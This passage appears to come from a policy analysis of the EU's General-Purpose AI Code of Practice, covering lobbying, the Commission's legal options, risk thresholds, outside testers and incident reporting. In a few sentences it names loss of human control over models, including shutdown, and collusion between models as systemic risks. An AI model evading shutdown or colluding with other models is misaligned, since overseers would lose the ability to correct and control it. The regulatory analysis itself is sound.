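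Nemitz and Oueslati were sceptical of such objections. They recalled that Google had first said it could not handle requests to remove content under the EU's right to erasure, and now deals with hundreds of thousands of items a year. They also wrote that carmakers have repeatedly protested against lower emission limits and met them shortly afterwards. These examples are grounds for some suspicion when a company says it can't comply with a rule, but they don't establish which objections to the Code were exaggerated.

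The car industry is also an awkward example. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests, so at least one manufacturer complained and then only appeared to comply. This supports Oueslati's earlier case for independent testers more than the claim that industry adapts once the rules are in place.

Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final, and took this as proof that signatures had little to do with the Code's substance. According to the April investigation, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". A conditional refusal fits the claim that companies were using their signatures to bargain, but it suggests that Meta did care about the substance.

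Some of the opponents were European. Nemitz and Oueslati cited Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral AI, who had said earlier in 2025 that market fragmentation and slow adoption of AI were bigger problems for Europe than regulation. Three days after their article appeared, Mensch and 45 other chief executives asked the EU to pause the Act's GPAI and high-risk duties for two years. Caroli and Uuk noted that this contradicted his earlier statement. They also mentioned a letter of 30 June in which 33 European founders and investors called the Code incomplete.

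### Could the Commission do without signatures?

Nemitz and Oueslati's advice depended on the Commission having a good alternative to a deal with the companies. Article 56 supports them on the main point. It allows the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that puts an EU law into effect, and so give it "general validity" throughout the Union. The article does not make approval depend on how many companies sign.

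They went too far in three other claims:

- **Alternative rules.** They wrote that the Commission "will have to" propose its own rules if the big companies stay out or if it does not formally approve the Code. Under Article 56 the Commission "may" do so, as Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* points out, and only if the Code is late or inadequate, not because companies refuse to sign.
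- **A stricter version.** They suggested that the Commission could adopt the Code "potentially in a more rigorous version". The Commission has since taken the view that it can only accept or reject a code as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudswoman questioned this position in an inquiry that she opened in February 2026, after a member of the European Parliament complained about the Code's treatment of energy use.
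- **Companies that do not sign.** They wrote that adoption would make the Code the official way to assess compliance and that non-signatories would have to comply in any case. Non-signatories must comply with the Act, but not necessarily by following the Code. General validity would probably make the Code a stronger yardstick without making each measure compulsory.

If the AI Office had found the Code inadequate, the Commission could have written stricter common rules itself. But that would have meant discarding nine months of the Chairs' work just before the GPAI duties began. The companies presumably knew this, so their threat not to sign gave them more leverage than Nemitz and Oueslati acknowledged.

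Nemitz and Oueslati's claim about American courts is weaker still. They argued that refusing to sign could count as negligence and that judges would eventually punish it with punitive damages. In a negligence case, a US court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a recognised safety code can be evidence of what reasonable care involves. But a company could answer that this Code was voluntary and foreign, and that it had protected people in another way. Punitive damages usually require something worse than carelessness, such as malice or recklessness. A refusal to sign might help a claimant's case, but they cited no judgment to support their prediction of punitive damages.

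### The letter to Ursula von der Leyen

Five days before the article came out, more than 40 academics, organisations and others made a similar appeal to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* quotes their warning that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency" and the rigour of safety testing when releasing models.

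The letter of 25 June contained more specific demands than the article, which CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* sets out:

- mandatory third-party testing of models with systemic risk
- regular reviews of the Code, with a procedure for emergency changes when a large-scale threat is imminent
- 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the AI Office as a whole

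The signatories defended the Code as a proportionate minimum. They wrote that most of its duties would fall on five to fifteen companies and overlapped with existing industry practice. Their criticism concerned the March draft, the latest public version. If some companies had already seen a newer version, as Nemitz and Oueslati claimed, the two sides were lobbying the Commission about different texts.

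The demand for outside testing matches the one that Oueslati and Lisa Soder had made in March, but this doesn't show that The Future Society was behind the letter. Neither CADE nor CAIDP names The Future Society as an organiser or signatory, though both list only some of the signatories, so it may still have signed. According to ALLAI's *Open Letter*, the group's president, Catelijne Muller, signed to help the Code withstand what she saw as a last-minute attack by lobbyists.

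## The verdict on the final Code and what has happened since, July 2025 to December 2026

The Future Society objected to the final Code as soon as the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* quotes the organisation's statement that providers had got what they wanted, "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management". The organisation said companies were now "ultimately responsible" for identifying systemic risks and setting the thresholds for unacceptable risk. Transformer quoted no praise from the statement, which came from the organisation itself, unlike the articles Amin Oueslati co-wrote in March and June.

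The charge concerns one of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. A hypothetical company can help show how far the charge holds. It has signed the chapter and is about to release a model more capable than any it has sold.

### Which risks the company must examine

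The company must assess four risks, whatever it thinks of them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The Code lists these four risks itself, rather than leaving companies to identify them. The first draft listed six. The Chairs left out large-scale discrimination and treated the automation of AI research as one possible cause of losing control.

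The company decides which risks beyond those four are systemic, but it must follow a procedure. It first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the Chairs' examples, which include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, the environment and child sexual abuse material. It must also consider past incidents and relevant information from the AI Office. It then keeps the risks it considers systemic, meaning those that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

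A company whose model treats people with certain names worse would therefore have to consider discrimination. It could still conclude, as the Chairs had in March, that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, and leave it out of the full assessment. It would have to describe its procedure to the AI Office but would not need the Office's agreement.

The Future Society was right about these other risks, although the third draft had left companies even more discretion. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, complained on 10 July that the duty to search for further risks had become stricter. Its complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that providers got what they wanted, at least on this point.

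### How much risk is acceptable

For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must then define tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must also describe the safeguards each tier would require, add a safety margin for faulty tests and later improvements, and justify the result. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and keep the model off the market or withdraw it where necessary.

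The chapter does not set a level of risk that every company must refuse. One company might decide never to release a model that could give a beginner substantial help with a known biological weapon. Another might release an equally capable model with filters and reserve its highest risk tier for a model that could design new weapons. Both could follow the Code, provided they could justify their choices.

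The requirement for an unreached tier prevents a company from using a scale whose top tier its model has already reached. But the company can meet the requirement by adding a higher tier each time this happens, though it would have to record and explain the change.

The Future Society was substantially right about thresholds. "Unilateral" goes a little too far, because the tiers must be "appropriate", which the chapter defines as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The AI Office can use that standard to challenge a company's limits, but it would have to show that a particular limit was inadequate, which is harder than showing that a company had exceeded a limit common to all companies.

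There is a good case for leaving fixed thresholds out of the Code. A model's test score depends on the tools testers give it and how hard they work to bring out its abilities, so two competent teams can get different results. A number set in 2025 might also have become useless within a year. These are strong reasons not to set a permanent number, but weaker reasons to let each company choose its own limit. The Chairs could have described in words a few outcomes that no signatory may accept, and the AI Office could have updated the tests for them as methods improved.

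In a statement accompanying the chapter, the responsible Chairs asked the Commission to review the text regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to provide continuing guidance. The Commission could use either route to introduce common thresholds later.

### Outside testers and the two exceptions

The Future Society's side did best on external evaluation. As Oueslati and Lisa Soder had proposed in March, the final text makes outside testing the default and exempts companies that search early and still find no evaluator. Its example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days, which matches the four weeks they had proposed, though this doesn't prove that their article persuaded the Chairs.

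The detailed requirements are also fairly demanding. Evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company. They must get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. The Chairs considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A company that finds no evaluator must explain this to the AI Office and account for the extra uncertainty this creates when it decides whether to release the model.

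However, the company still chooses the evaluator and judges who is qualified. The chapter sets criteria for qualification, such as expertise in the risk and good information security, but not the kind of accreditation scheme Soder and Oueslati wanted. Evaluators also don't have to examine a risk that the company has decided is not systemic. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* welcomed the requirement for outside evaluations but asked for more detailed guidance on them in later versions.

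The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, known as the reference model. To use it, the company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and have no other known difference that would make it more dangerous. The imaginary company could hardly claim this for its most capable model yet. The exception matters more for smaller or cheaper versions, where it seems sensible.

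The choice of reference model is more troubling. A model can qualify as a reference model if it was on the market before the chapter came out, even if it never went through the Code's risk assessment. Transformer reported that xAI launched Grok 4 in the week of publication, apparently without releasing any safety information. If Grok 4 reached the EU market before the chapter came out, xAI could try to use it as a reference model. Reasonable grounds to believe that Grok 4's risks were unacceptable would rule this out, but xAI would be the first to judge whether such grounds existed. This loophole shrinks as models improve, because fewer new models will score no higher than a model from July 2025.

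After release, the company must also give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators could find something the company's own tests had missed, but the model would already be in use.

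### What the AI Office learns, and when

The AI Office sees the company's general limits before it sees the model's results. The company must finalize its risk framework, which contains the tiers, at least two weeks before releasing a model, and give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it. It has until the day of release to provide the report on the model itself.

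That report must contain the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and all evaluation results relevant to the risks. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can check whether the company describes the test fairly. The company must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

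If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The think tank Pour Demain objected that risky models could reach the market without the necessary checks. The company does have to complete its own assessment before release, but no public authority has to approve the model, and officials may not see the evidence until people are already using it.

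The public sees much less, because companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Pour Demain's Jimmy Farrell called this "underwhelming". The central complaint is also harder to test, because outsiders such as The Future Society can't compare the full justifications that different companies give for their limits.

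Companies have the least freedom when something goes wrong. The chapter sets deadlines for the first report to the AI Office, which run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
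| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company must report even if it only has good reason to suspect that its model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Unlike the first draft, the final Code does not require a separate incident report for a near-miss, but a near-miss can oblige the company to update its report on the model.

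Whistleblowers fared worse. Under Commitment 8, the company must divide responsibility for risk clearly among its managers and promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code mentions not retaliating against staff who report risks to the authorities only as one example of such a culture. The Chairs acknowledged the limits of existing legal protection and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for anonymous reports.

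### Too weak and too heavy

The chapter's Chairs called it "the best framework of its kind in the world" and wrote that they had made difficult trade-offs under legal constraints. Their defence depended heavily on what the Commission did next. They made the same staffing request as the June letter to Ursula von der Leyen, and also wanted higher pay for technical experts and a team to follow developments in frontier AI, which they said was nobody's job at the time.

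These requests matter for The Future Society's complaint because a company that must justify its limits to well-staffed experts has less freedom than one whose report goes unread. The Chairs also said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the law's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Unless the Commission adjusted the threshold, the same officials would have far more reports to read.

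Several members of the European Parliament were closer to The Future Society's view. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a group including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim Van Sparrentak criticised late cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. They also complained that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. This fits the claim of privileged access that Oueslati and Paul Nemitz made in June, but "reportedly" suggests that the members were relying on others' accounts.

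Benifei was less negative in a separate statement. He said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had won "important concessions" and so had no excuse for not following the Code. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen described the Code as "aligned with their needs", referring to everyone who had helped to design it.

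IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) quotes a CCIA statement complaining that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". But CCIA policy manager Boniface de Champris conceded that the Chairs had streamlined the safety and security measures, according to Andrews. Some of his sharper criticism was that the copyright rules on complaints and opt-outs had got worse.

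CCIA and The Future Society could both be right, because a company may have to test its model for weeks, hire outsiders, write a long report and update it every six months, and still choose for itself how much risk is acceptable. Companies did win at least one argument about the workload. They no longer have to send the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed, which answers one of their more sensible objections to the second draft.

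### Who signed, and what the AI Office can now do

On the day of publication, Google and OpenAI told the New York Times that they were reviewing the text, and Microsoft declined to comment (Satariano, 2025, *European Union Unveils Rules for Powerful A.I. Systems*). Mistral was the first to say it would sign, telling Politico that the rules were "manageable", which made it harder for much larger American companies to argue that they couldn't cope with them.

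OpenAI and Anthropic soon announced they would sign too, as Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* notes. Google, Microsoft and Amazon followed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

These decisions don't settle whether the Chairs conceded too much. Companies might sign a weak code because it requires little of them, or a strong one because they would otherwise have to persuade the Commission on their own. Meta's refusal counts against the idea that every large provider got what it wanted. xAI's choice is also awkward for the critics, since the company accepted the chapter they considered too lenient and rejected the other two, although a lenient chapter is also easy to accept.

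The Commission and the member states' AI Board approved the Code in the week before the GPAI duties began on 2 August 2025, according to Partnership on AI. They accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance, but this did not give it general validity throughout the EU.

Until enforcement began on 2 August 2026, signatories chose their thresholds without any risk of a fine from the AI Office. The Commission can now demand documents about newer models and have the models evaluated, if necessary by independent experts it appoints. It can order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can also alert the AI Office to a model it believes poses a systemic risk.

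These powers limit the discretion The Future Society complained about, because a company's judgement is no longer final once its model is on sale. But the company still sets the limit, applies it and releases the model first, and the AI Office must then find a reason to intervene.

The Future Society has since drawn press attention mostly for other work. Its press page lists coverage of its call for international "red lines" for AI in autumn 2025 and of a proposed US database of AI threats that December. In May 2026 it added a TechPolicy.Press article, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, about AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

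Agents are also difficult for the Code to cover. Companies must test a model with the tools they expect it to have, and the chapter lists autonomy and collusion with other models as possible sources of risk. But the chapter binds only the companies that make the models. A business that connects a model to its email, bank account and customer records has no duties under it, even though the business may have created much of the danger.
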